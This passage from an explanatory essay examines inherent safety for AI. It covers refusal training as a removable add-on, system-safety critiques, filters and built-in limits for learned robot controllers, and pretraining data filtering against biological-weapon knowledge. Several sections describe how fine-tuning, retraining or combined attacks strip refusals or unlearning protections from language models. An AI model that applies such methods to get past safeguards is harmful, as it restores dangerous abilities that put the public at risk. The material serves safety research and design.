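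Here the cropping removes the hazard, while interpretability only made it visible. If nobody looks, or the doctor does not recognise the mark as a problem, the model is as dangerous as before. Interpretability is therefore a useful aid to inherently safe design, but it does not count as inherent safety by itself.

Excluding a feature has a better claim to inherent safety. A model that never receives the corner of the picture cannot respond to the mark, whatever its parameters. But pictures from the portable machine may also differ in contrast, or show patients lying down. The model can learn to recognise the machine from those signs and make the same mistake, so excluding the mark removes only one of the ways the hazard can arise.

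The designer also has to know which features are causes, which is harder than knowing that hydrogen burns. Dobbe reports Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's criticism that causal methods can mistake the features that make up a social category for its causes or effects. In such cases there is no separate cause to isolate, so the designer has no clear rule about what to exclude.

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) extended the proposal to robots, decisions about people, and online services. Training a complicated model and explaining its decisions afterwards is a popular shortcut, but the paper did not count it as inherently safe design because the explanation is not the rule the model uses. By the same standard, much of the research on the inner workings of language models is inspection, since it studies networks that have already been trained.

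Later work has kept part of the idea. The Philadelphia researchers thought people should consider a model unsafe if it makes a correct prediction for the wrong reasons. *Position* focuses more on unwanted abilities than on accidental patterns, and recommends combining several kinds of control because each fails in a different way. This is closer to adding safety layers than to designing the hazard out, as in Varshney's example of an airship without hydrogen.

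### Is refusal training an add-on?

A language model first learns to predict text and acquires many abilities by doing so. Its developer then trains it to give useful answers and decline harmful requests. This refusal training changes the same parameters that store everything else the model has learned, so there is no separate refusal component that someone could remove.

Refusal training raises the same difficulty as the thick pressure vessel, and the comparison with a thinner vessel applies here too. The equivalent of the thinner vessel is a set of parameters with which the model does its ordinary work but no longer refuses. If someone with a copy of the model can find such a set by training it a little more, the model will still translate, write code and answer questions, including dangerous ones. In that case refusal training is an add-on, even though it changes the model's own parameters.

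A protection's location is a poor guide to whether it is inherent. A limit on a robot's motor can be inherent even though it is outside the model. Refusal training is inside the model, but it isn't inherent because it leaves the dangerous ability in place.

Most users of a commercial model cannot retrain it, because the company keeps the parameters on its own computers. They can only look for prompts that the refusal training does not cover. This makes the protection harder to remove, just as a welded blade guard is harder to remove than a clipped one, but the model still has the hazardous capability.

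The training is also unlikely to cover everything. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, expect it to be imperfect because a language model has huge numbers of rare defects. If there are a million defects and each appears in one conversation in a billion, together they spoil about one conversation in 1,000. Finding and correcting 10,000 of them would take a great deal of work and reduce the problem by only 1 per cent.

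The result changes if the hazard is a tendency instead of an ability. Suppose a model often insults its users without being asked, and training makes it polite. The hazard was the tendency to insult, so under the definition the training has reduced the hazard itself, not restrained a model that still "wants" to be rude. But later training for another purpose could bring the rudeness back. Chemical engineers would therefore have reason to hesitate to call this inherent safety, which they require to be inseparable from the process.

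Hardly anyone will work to make a polite model rude, but a person who wants instructions for a weapon has a strong motive to get past a refusal.

### Does safety belong only to the whole system?

System safety engineering studies how accidents arise from interactions among parts, people and organisations. Its best-known figure, Nancy Leveson of MIT, argues that safety is a property of the whole system. By this argument, it makes little sense to call any model safe in itself.

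Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, illustrates the point with a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were warming up a reactor with ethylbenzene after a maintenance stop when an unexpected reaction produced gas. An automatic system closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out, but this also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle, and the reactor exploded even though the protective devices had all worked as designed.

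Everyone at the plant had believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst, and tests had once shown that it did not. But the catalyst's composition changed over the years, and nobody repeated the tests. The plant lost an inherent protection without anyone deciding to remove it. AI developers run the same risk each time they retrain a model. A limit built into the architecture survives retraining, but a good test result for the old parameters is much weaker evidence about the new ones.

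Dobbe applies Leveson's work to AI using the example of software that predicts where crimes will happen. Engineers may correct the model's outputs for bias, but if officers already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will keep making more arrests there. Those arrests then become training data for the next version. Changing the model alone cannot break this cycle. Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) likewise criticises the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts, for concentrating on technical remedies. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) tests a practical alternative by applying one of Leveson's methods, which analyses the model, its developers and its users together.

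Misuse is the clearest example of the objection. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, consider phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the harm is in the linked web page, which the model is never shown. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only if it refused to write any emails. They conclude that the main defences should be outside the model, for instance in the software that scans incoming mail.

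After a workshop on Leveson's methods, Snover reached a similar view in *AI Safety Is a Category Error*. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Snover argues that people mistakenly treat AI as a system when it is a component of one, and that they should build safe systems instead of waiting for safe AI.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some protections make sense in the model and others in the system around it, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed a few exceptions. They think it important that models refuse to produce material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

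Examples from other fields of engineering support the reply. A bicycle frame cannot make cycling safe, because safety also depends on roads, traffic and riders, but the Rover's frame reduced one specific hazard on every road. A component can do this whenever the hazard is in the component, as flammability is in a solvent, but not when the same output is harmless in one setting and harmful in another, as with the email.

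The system-safety school accepts inherent safety but rejects the inference from "this model lacks hazard X" to "this model is safe". Leveson wants engineers to design safety in from the beginning, and Dobbe notes that Leveson's definition of a hazard, as a state the system should never be in, gives them more freedom to design hazards out.

### Why testing cannot replace an understood design

A company might answer that it doesn't need to understand a model if it tests it enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, show why this fails for the most dangerous uses. After n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is only about even. A simple calculation gives the same result. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of n more successes after n successes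 is

(n + 1)/(2n + 1)

which is close to one half when n is large.

Commercial aircraft must have no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, the test would last more than a century.

Engineers certify aircraft anyway, because they also study the design. If this study makes them 95 per cent confident that a system has no faults, then by Bloomfield and Rushby's account, n hours without failure justify expecting about 10n more failure-free hours. A practical test of 10,000 hours can therefore support the first 100,000 hours of service, and experience from that period can support the next period.

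The 95 per cent has to come from knowing how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning, since training produces the behaviour by experiment and the result is too opaque to examine in detail. They call proposals for AI with mathematical safety guarantees speculative. They recommend assuming that the model cannot be trusted and putting simpler systems around it to check what it does.

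Their argument is strong for a model's behaviour as a whole, but weaker for a single property that the designer built in. An engineer can tell that the steering controller above never commands more than 10° without understanding the network's parameters, because one line of the design sets that limit, and that line is as easy to inspect as a bicycle frame. Inherent safety in a learned system may therefore be possible only in the parts that a person designed.

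They acknowledge that their own remedy also has a weak point. A program that checks a self-driving car has to locate the other vehicles, which usually requires machine learning. If fog causes both the driving model and the checker to make errors, the second layer adds little protection. They suggest making the two as different as possible and guarding the checker with something simpler.

### Guardrails and rules

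AI companies often call their protective checks "guardrails". The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announces *AI Guardrails: concepts, models and methods*, questions whether this idea is too simple. The York researchers look to safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk, especially in general-purpose AI.

Using the word "guardrail" for both a filter that checks a chatbot's answers and a company's rules for its users can mislead, because it suggests that they are as reliable as a guardrail beside a road. In the chemical engineers' ranking, the roadside guardrail is a passive measure. The filter is an active one, which can fail either to recognise a harmful answer or to block it, and the company's rules are only procedural.

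A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A later, broader proposal from York, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), calls for a safety case that covers the technology and the people and organisations around it, whether the AI is narrow or general-purpose.

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to take safety measures in a set order. They must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. They must then control the risks they cannot eliminate, and give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system. These steps closely resemble the three in ISO 12100. But the article refers to reducing risk, which is easier than removing a hazard, so a provider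 could probably count refusal training as part of the design.

When the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, it set August 2026 as the date the rules would start to apply to most high-risk systems, and August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

International standards approach the subject through functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. The main document, ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, covers AI used inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements. The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, lists it alongside ISO/PAS 8800:2024, which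 deals with AI in road vehicles.

In most industries, a functional safety assessment starts by identifying the hazards and then estimates their likelihood and consequences, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Engineers can do this for a lorry that drives itself on motorways, because they can list the situations it will meet. Dietterich points out that general-purpose AI has no defined area of use unless somebody has adapted it to a narrow task. Its developer therefore has trouble identifying the hazards, which has to happen before anyone can design them out.

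## Can a learned controller for a physical machine be made safe by construction?

A drone or a delivery robot has a much narrower job than a chatbot, so its designers can usually list the ways it might hurt someone. They can build protection into the machine's body, the mathematical form of its controller, or a separate program that checks each command. A learned controller is safe by construction if its form guarantees a stated property, such as a maximum speed, whatever values training gives its parameters.

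### Bodies that balance themselves

A machine's body limits what any controller can achieve. Even a perfect braking program could not have slowed a high-wheeler at more than about 0.17 g without throwing its rider. A well-designed body can also reduce how much the controller has to do.

A riderless bicycle often stays upright while it rolls because it steers into each lean, which brings its wheels back under its weight. It can do this without the gyroscopic effect of the spinning front wheel and without "trail" (the tyre touching the road behind the steering axis, like the castor of a shopping trolley), although engineers long believed that it needed at least one of them. Kooijman, Meijaard and colleagues built a bicycle with neither, described in *A Bicycle Can Be Self-Stable Without Gyroscopic or Caster Effects* (2011). Extra wheels spun backwards to cancel the gyroscopic effect, and the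 front wheel touched the ground 4 mm ahead of the steering axis. They calculated that it would balance by itself above 2.3 m/s (8.3 km/h). When they pushed it off, it stayed upright until it had slowed to about 2 m/s, and at higher speeds it recovered from a sideways blow.

The bicycle balanced because of where its mass was. The front part carried its mass low and ahead of the steering axis, so on its own it would have toppled faster than the taller rear part. Because a hinge joined the two parts, this difference in falling speed turned the front wheel towards the fall without a sensor or motor.

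The researchers found no simple recipe for this kind of stability. Some bicycles with both trail and a gyroscopic effect are unstable at every speed, and moving only the front mass can make almost any self-stable bicycle unstable. So a designer has to calculate the behaviour of the whole machine. The wrong theory did riders no harm, because a bicycle's stability does not depend on a theory. Many control programs, however, calculate each command from a model of the machine, so an error in the model can make the command wrong.

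Passive walking machines apply the same idea to legs. They have no motors or controller, but walk down a gentle slope with a gait much like a person's. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology added ankle motors and a learned controller with only 35 parameters to a body of this kind. Because of the body's design, the untrained robot lost energy at every step on level ground and rocked to a standstill. The design also made learning quick. The robot learned to walk in about ten minutes, or 600 steps, without practice in simulation.

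Other robots need constant control to stay upright. ISO has drafted a separate standard for industrial ones, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which covers "self-balancing" robots on legs or wheels. Cutting the power makes many machines safe, but it may make a two-legged robot fall on someone nearby. The balancing software is an essential part of the robot, like the computers of an unstable fighter aircraft, but it doesn't make the robot inherently safe.

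### Light and soft robots

A robot arm can also hurt someone by hitting them. How fast it can safely move depends on the energy E that the struck part of the body can absorb, and on the "reduced mass" μ of the collision:

v = √(2E/μ), where μ = (robot mass × body mass) ÷ (robot mass + body mass)

The masses of the robot and the person here are effective masses, meaning only the mass that takes part in the collision. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety limits, explains that a lighter robot has a smaller reduced mass and can therefore move faster. Suppose the struck body part has an effective mass of 5 kg and can absorb 0.5 joules. If that part is pinned against a table so that it can't move away, the reduced mass equals the robot's effective mass.

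| Robot's effective mass | Safe speed if the person can move away | Safe speed if the body part is pinned |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 0.84 m/s | 0.71 m/s |
| 20 kg | 0.50 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| 200 kg | 0.45 m/s | 0.07 m/s |

Lightness therefore matters most when the person is trapped. An arm's effective mass also depends on its posture, so a controller can reduce that mass further by choosing how the arm bends.

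Besides light construction, *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (2024) recommends springy joints and soft, energy-absorbing skin. By the removal test, the skin is an add-on because the arm would work as before if someone peeled it off, whereas removing the arm's lightness would mean building a heavier arm.

A soft robot can still press too hard if its controller keeps pushing. *Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) therefore adds a program that limits the force. The program uses the known shape and stiffness of the surroundings to work out where the robot's tip may go, and it kept a real air-driven robot within the force limit. *Contact-Aware Safety in Soft Robots Using High-Order Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2025) points out that forbidding all contact makes a robot overcautious and prevents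 it from working closely with people. Limiting contact force avoids these problems, and it suits soft robots particularly well because light contact does little harm.

### A speed limit for a cart

A simple example shows how a limit can work either in a separate program or in the controller itself. Suppose a controller sets the speed u of a small cart that is moving towards a wall. The cart's position is x, and the wall is at x = 1 m. A safety filter, which is a separate program that checks each command, allows a speed of at most

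u ≤ k(1 − x)

With k = 2 per second and the cart at x = 0.9, the limit is 0.2 m/s. The filter reduces a command of 0.5 m/s to 0.2 m/s and leaves a command of 0.1 m/s unchanged. The limit shrinks with the remaining distance, so the cart can approach the wall but never reach it.

Engineers call this method a control barrier function. The barrier function h is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the edge of danger. Here h is the remaining distance, 1 − x, and the filter keeps h from shrinking faster than k × h per second. A drone can move in several directions, so its filter usually solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the one the controller proposed.

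A "shield" is usually blunter and replaces a forbidden action with a safe one. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) contrasts both methods with soft constraints, such as penalties during training, which typically guarantee safety only on average or after training.

Filters can also be part of the training. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) introduced a "safety layer" that corrects a network's proposed actions. In the researchers' video of one task, a simulated spaceship flying along a corridor turns red whenever the layer is correcting it strongly. It turns red less often as training goes on, because the network gradually learns to avoid the walls itself.

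The cart's designer can do without a filter by building the limit into the formula for the command:

u = k(1 − x) − softplus(n(x))

Here n(x) is the output of a neural network, and softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive, so the network can only subtract from the limit. At x = 0.9, the cart never gets a command above 0.2 m/s, whatever the network's parameters. For example, if n is −2, the command is about 0.07 m/s.

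The two designs give different results in the removal test. If someone bypasses the filter, a controller that commands 0.5 m/s will drive the cart into the wall at that speed. Deleting k(1 − x) from the formula leaves the cart able only to reverse, so it no longer does its job.

Even so, a formula is easier to alter than a bicycle frame. If the cart receives a new command every 0.1 seconds, a k of 2 is safe. If someone changed k to 20, the speed limit at x = 0.9 would be 2 m/s. At that speed, the cart would travel 20 cm before its next command, but it would have only 10 cm left. The guarantee holds for any parameter values that training can produce, but a person can still break it by editing the program.

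### Networks that are always stable

Some controllers keep an internal state, a set of numbers carried from one moment to the next. Small disturbances in this state can grow until the controller behaves wildly. The simplest case has a single number s that changes at each step by the rule

next s = a × s + input

Suppose two copies of the controller start with different values of s but receive the same inputs. At each step, the gap between them is multiplied by a, so it grows if a is greater than 1. The designer can prevent this by setting a = tanh(θ) and letting training choose θ. Then a always lies between −1 and 1, so the gap shrinks whatever value of θ training chooses. With a = 0.8, about a tenth of the gap is left after ten steps.

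Recurrent equilibrium networks extend this to controllers with many internal numbers. *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (2021) proves that every network of this form is "contracting", meaning that such gaps always die away. It also proves that a limited change in the input can cause only a limited change in the output. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021), a tutorial, explains that ordinary training methods can adjust the parameters freely, because no adjustment can make the network unstable. The output of one layer appears on both sides of its own equation, so the computer has to solve for it at each step. *R2DN* (2025) offers a related form designed for larger networks.

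Engineers also build controllers around energy. A Lyapunov function is a quantity, often similar to energy, that the controller keeps from rising, so the machine settles like a ball in a bowl. A passive controller cannot give out more energy than it has stored or received. For instance, a network might choose the shape of an imaginary spring that pulls a robot arm towards its target, and the strength of an imaginary friction that slows it. If the friction is never negative and nothing else pushes the arm, the arm cannot gain more energy than the spring held at the start. With 5 joules in the spring and an effective mass of 2 kg, an arm that starts at rest can never exceed about 2.2 m/s.

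A stable controller can still be unsafe. For example, one that always commands 0.5 m/s is stable but drives the cart into the wall.

A stable controller can also make the machine unstable. Suppose a controller with no internal state tries to hold the cart at x = 0.5, and every 0.1 seconds it commands a speed of 30 times the remaining distance. If the cart is 1 cm short, it moves 3 cm and ends up 2 cm too far forward. The next two corrections leave it 4 cm too far back and then 8 cm too far forward, and the error keeps doubling. The designer can prevent this by limiting how strongly the controller responds, but choosing the right limit requires a correct model of the cart.

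### Is a built-in limit better than a filter?

Training on safe examples is not enough to make a controller safe. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) tested robot models that had learned from demonstrations, with limits set at the most extreme values in the training data so that every demonstration was within them. In a task that involved lifting a pot, one model stayed within its position limits in only 84 per cent of steps, and another in 15 per cent. In a task that involved placing a shoe, the figures were 20 and 6 per cent. Limits this tight are artificial, so most of these violations would probably have done no harm, but the results show that a network can leave the range of its examples even in familiar conditions.

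*Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared built-in limits with filters in a simulation where a point had to travel past three obstacles to a goal. The filters corrected a simple controller that headed straight for the goal. The paper scored each method by how far its final commands departed from that controller's, with lower scores better. Neither method broke a limit. The network with built-in limits had an average score of 226, compared with 379 to 1,095 for the filters. A network that was only penalised for unsafe commands during training broke the limits in 2.7 per cent of cases.

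The lower cost may not be due to building the limit into the network. The built-in network also learned how quickly the limit should tighten near an obstacle (the role of k in the cart example), while the filters started from values that people had chosen. When the researchers fixed this value at a poor setting, the built-in network could not reach the goal either. The costs also varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 95 over five training runs.

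The two designs are more alike than their names suggest. Zhao and colleagues' network first produces an unrestricted command, then corrects it if it breaks a limit. Someone who can edit the program could skip the correction, but the cart's formula has no such step to skip.

Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, tried this with a similar design. Their simulated drone flew through narrow mazes using laser distance measurements, and a safety layer corrected any acceleration outside a permitted range. They trained some networks with the layer and others without it, then flew both kinds with the layer on and off. The table gives the number of flights out of 108 that reached the goal:

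| Training examples | Trained with layer, layer on | Trained with layer, layer off | Trained without layer, layer on | Trained without layer, layer off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 78 | 60 | 90 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 54 | 102 | 90 |
| About 83,000 | 96 | 72 | 102 | 102 |

Training with the layer worked much better than adding it afterwards when there were the fewest examples, but slightly worse when there were more. No flight touched a wall with the layer on. Six did with it off, all at the same bend and all using networks from a single training run. The other unsuccessful flights ran out of time.

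This layer is an add-on by the removal test, even when the networks are trained with it. With the layer off, the drone still reached the goal in at least half its flights but could hit walls again. However, networks trained with the layer reached the goal 24 to 40 per cent less often without it, so people have less reason to remove it than to remove a guard that slows their work.

A larger test on 72 further mazes gave a better estimate of the danger. Without the layer, networks trained on the fewest examples hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights, or 1.4 per cent. Adding the layer prevented all the collisions, but fewer flights reached the goal. Before any training, every flight without the layer hit a wall, while flights with it avoided the walls but never reached the goal.

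A good safety filter does not always reduce performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tested filters on two simulated robot tasks. With a filter that simulated what would happen next, the robots committed no safety violations and scored at least as well as unfiltered ones. A filter that needed less computation, because it relied on a learned estimate of the danger, reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

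### When the sensor is wrong

Both versions of the cart's limit use a measured position. Suppose the sensor reads 0.1 m short, showing 0.8 m when the cart is at 0.9 m. The filter and the built-in formula both allow 0.4 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s. When the cart touches the wall, the sensor shows 0.9 m and both still allow 0.2 m/s. Building the limit into the network makes it harder to remove but does not correct the sensor's error.

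This weakness is common. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), engineers often design a controller assuming that estimates of the machine's state will at least become correct over time.

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) demonstrated the problem on a four-legged robot. The robot underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18 per cent, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. It entered the forbidden zone around an obstacle in three of ten runs with a standard barrier-function filter, and in none of ten with a filter that allowed for the errors. Ten runs each are too few to be sure of the difference, but drone simulations support it. In 1,000 simulated flights with large errors, 17.7 per cent were unsafe with the standard filter and none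 with the new one.

The cart's designer can also subtract the largest expected sensor error from the remaining distance. If that error is 0.1 m, the limit becomes k(0.9 − measured x), and the cart in the example stops at the wall without hitting it. But when the sensor is accurate, the cart stops 10 cm short, and if the error is larger than expected, it can still hit the wall. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) similarly preserves the original guarantee only for small errors, and warns that too large an allowance makes the commands jump in response to tiny changes in the readings.

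Correcting what the controller receives may work better than correcting its commands. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, simulated delivery drones with faulty satellite positioning, which made other drones seem further away than they were. A learned controller told each drone to speed up, slow down or hold its speed. They calculated the most dangerous arrangement of traffic consistent with the faulty readings. When a filter used this arrangement to overrule the controller, the number of near-collisions hardly changed. When the controller received the arrangement as input instead, near-collisions fell from an average of 0.24 per simulation to 0.02.

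They think the filter failed because it checked only one second ahead, while the controller had learned to avoid conflicts through a series of speed changes. A filter included in training might have done better. However, when positioning was accurate, the corrected input raised near-collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per simulation.

The cart's body can limit the damage without knowing where the wall is. This table shows the highest speed at which the cart could hit the wall:

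| Protection | Sensor correct | Sensor reads 0.1 m short | Sensor reads 0.5 m short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit, in a filter or built in | No collision | 0.2 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| Motor that cannot exceed 0.3 m/s | 0.3 m/s | 0.3 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| Both | No collision | 0.2 m/s | 0.3 m/s |

If the cart weighs 10 kg, it carries 5 joules of kinetic energy at 1.0 m/s but only 0.45 joules at 0.3 m/s. A soft bumper also reduces the force of a collision. At 1.0 m/s, the average force is about 5,000 newtons if the cart's hard front compresses by 1 mm, but about 250 newtons if a bumper compresses by 2 cm. The bumper is an add-on, since the cart drives just as well without it, but it needs no sensor.

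The weak motor does not prevent a collision by itself, and it slows the cart everywhere. The cart takes 33 seconds to travel a 10 m corridor at 0.3 m/s, compared with 10 seconds at 1 m/s. The speed limit slows the cart only near the wall, so a designer who needs a fast cart will have to rely more on that limit.

### Guarantees cover only what they state

The cart's formula limits its forward speed but not its reverse speed. If n is 10 at x = 0.9, the command is −9.8 m/s, and the cart reverses as fast as its motor allows. The designer could prevent this by having the network output a number between 0 and 1 and multiplying k(1 − x) by it. But somebody would have to think of the hazard first, and the new formula still wouldn't keep the cart from hitting a cat in front of the wall.

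The guarantee also assumes that the cart changes speed instantly. At x = 0.5 the limit is 1 m/s. If a wet floor lets the cart slow by only 0.5 m/s each second, it needs one metre to stop from that speed but has only half a metre. It hits the wall at about 0.7 m/s, although the controller never commanded more than the limit.

Findeisen and colleagues saw something similar when they simulated a gust of wind. Some drones left their permitted region even though every command had satisfied the limit, because the guarantee covered only motion without wind. According to *Science of Safe AI*, control engineers have traditionally guaranteed safety under normal conditions, and learned vision and control make even this difficult to verify. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee is also conditional, since it requires a valid barrier function to start with and at least one safe command in every situation.

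Filters have the same gaps as built-in limits, so the gaps don't favor filters, but they do make it important to state exactly what either one guarantees. The program can guarantee that the cart never receives a command above k(1 − x), but whether the cart hits the wall also depends on the sensor, the brakes and the floor.

### The case for a separate filter

Engineers can verify a filter without understanding the network it protects, and can keep the same filter when they retrain or replace the network. Findeisen and colleagues tested an extreme case in which networks continued to learn during flight. About two thirds of the networks' proposed commands broke the limit, and the filter corrected every one. Without the filter, the drones hit walls in nearly every flight.

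Regulators may also want a guarantee that does not depend on learned behaviour. Zongo and Wei acknowledge that their filter provides one, while their more successful method relies on the controller responding sensibly to the corrected input. They suggest this might justify using a filter where certification requires a formal proof. But enforcing the filter's condition hardly reduced near-collisions in their simulations, so a regulator would also need evidence that it was the right condition to enforce.

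A built-in limit can be easy to update too, if it is a visible part of the formula. If the wall moves to x = 0.8, the engineer changes one number in either version of the cart. The network may then drive badly, because it was trained with the wall in its old place, but the cart will still stay within the new limit. Updating is harder when a property depends on the form of the whole network, as stability does in a recurrent equilibrium network. Switching to a different property may mean choosing a new form and training again.

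Computing speed rarely rules out either approach. Findeisen and colleagues' network and safety layer together took 22 millionths of a second per command on a laptop processor, and the drone needed a new command only every tenth of a second. An earlier version fitted on a small microcontroller.

Verifying the layer separately from the network can show that the drone is safe, but not that it is useful. With 10,000 training examples, the drones trained without the layer reached the goal in 90 of 108 flights, but in only 60 once the researchers added it. On at least one bend, the layer stopped the drone. The drone's measurements then stayed the same, so the network kept outputting the same command and the layer kept reducing it to zero. Even if engineers had verified the layer perfectly, they would not have known this would happen until they flew the layer and network together.

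## Can a language model be built without a dangerous ability?

The cart's designer could write its speed limit as a formula because a sensor can measure the distance to a wall, but nobody has a formula that separates a useful biology lesson from help with a biological weapon. A developer can still follow Kletz's rule that what you don't have can't leak by leaving dangerous material out of the model's training data.

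### How developers filter training data

A language model's longest stage of training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in a collection of hundreds of millions of documents. That is too many for people to read, so a program has to sort them. By 2025 several AI companies had said they filtered their data for harmful content, but none had explained exactly how, or how well it worked. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) published a filter and the models they trained on the filtered data.

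They wanted to keep out knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. For safety, they worked with a stand-in, which was biology related to such weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Their filter had four steps:

1. They gave an existing language model 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects and had it list the key terms, such as "pathogen".
2. A program searched the whole collection for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92 per cent of the total, went straight into the training data.
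3. A small neural network read the rest and estimated how likely each document was to contain unwanted material. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 labelled examples.
4. The program discarded every document that scored above a set threshold and kept the others.

The word search takes very little computing and leaves only about one document in twelve for the slower network to read. The network used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

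O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For the strictest version, they skipped the neural network and discarded every document the word search had flagged, 8.4 per cent of the pretraining set. For another, they used the network in the last stage of training, and it cleared nearly half of the flagged documents for use.

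The filtered models' ignorance was hard to measure with the standard test, WMDP-Bio. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing should score 25 per cent, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version that did not show the model the four options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Outside biology, they showed no loss of ability on general tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

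### Does the ignorance last?

Applying the removal test to a filtered model requires retraining a copy of it. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of the material they had left out, in 10,000 small adjustments, or steps. The models still resisted the retraining, whereas earlier protections had generally failed within a few hundred steps.

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of "unlearning", which means trying to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. Circuit breaking adjusts a trained model to scramble its internal calculations on unwanted subjects while leaving those on other subjects unchanged. Before any retraining, it did about as well as filtering, and better on the multiple-choice questions. But when the researchers retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working,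 while the filtered models' scores did not change. A company that adapts a circuit-broken model to its own documents could therefore undo the protection by accident.

This difference fits an explanation from Jain and colleagues (2023), whom O'Brien and colleagues quote. Later training usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves the abilities intact, so a little more training can bring them back. Such a wrapper is an add-on, like refusal training. A filtered model has no wrapper to remove, so restoring the hazard means supplying the knowledge that the developer left out.

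The retraining used only about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think the main obstacle would be finding good material. The WMDP documents and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect. They have not tested how much of it an attacker would need.

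The models were also weaker than others of their size, had not been trained as chatbots, and were tested on only one subject. One type of attack raised their scores on the multiple-choice test, though not on the harder one. Tests like these can show that a protection fails, but even if it passes, someone may later find a better attack.

The researchers also tried adding false information about the unwanted subjects to the training data, hoping to keep the models ignorant even longer. This had no clear benefit over leaving the subjects out, and it often raised the models' scores. They suspect that even wrong text about biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

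### Useful knowledge goes out with the dangerous

Any filter has to sort material that people use for both good and bad purposes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* finds 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but 56 per cent of the documents it flags are harmless. A stricter threshold for flagging would discard fewer harmless documents but let more hazardous ones through.

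Discarding the documents is most likely to hinder people who work on the same diseases for good reasons. A filtered model may be as good as ever at law and physics but worse at helping someone develop a vaccine. The finding of "no loss of ability" does not rule this out, because it concerns subjects unrelated to the ones removed.

The overlap between useful and dangerous abilities is even greater for hacking. Fixing a flaw in software and exploiting it both require finding it first. A developer could leave manuals written for criminals out of the training data, but a model that is very good at understanding code would probably still learn to find the flaws.

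Filtering should therefore work best for precise facts that appear in only a few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why it worked for them. It is much less promising for a general skill that a model can learn from almost any good example.

### What the model can look up or work out

A model that lacks a fact may still be able to use that fact if it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and asked each one twice, once alone and once with the summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they had the summary.

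This matters because many assistants can now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could find the same information with a search engine, so the model adds little. That is only partly reassuring, because a novice may not understand a scientific paper they find, and explaining difficult writing is one of the main uses of language models.

Circuit breaking did better here, as models with it often failed to answer even when the summary contained the answer. Adding it to a filtered model also stopped some attacks that got past filtering alone. But every combination of defenses failed when the researchers used several kinds of attack together.

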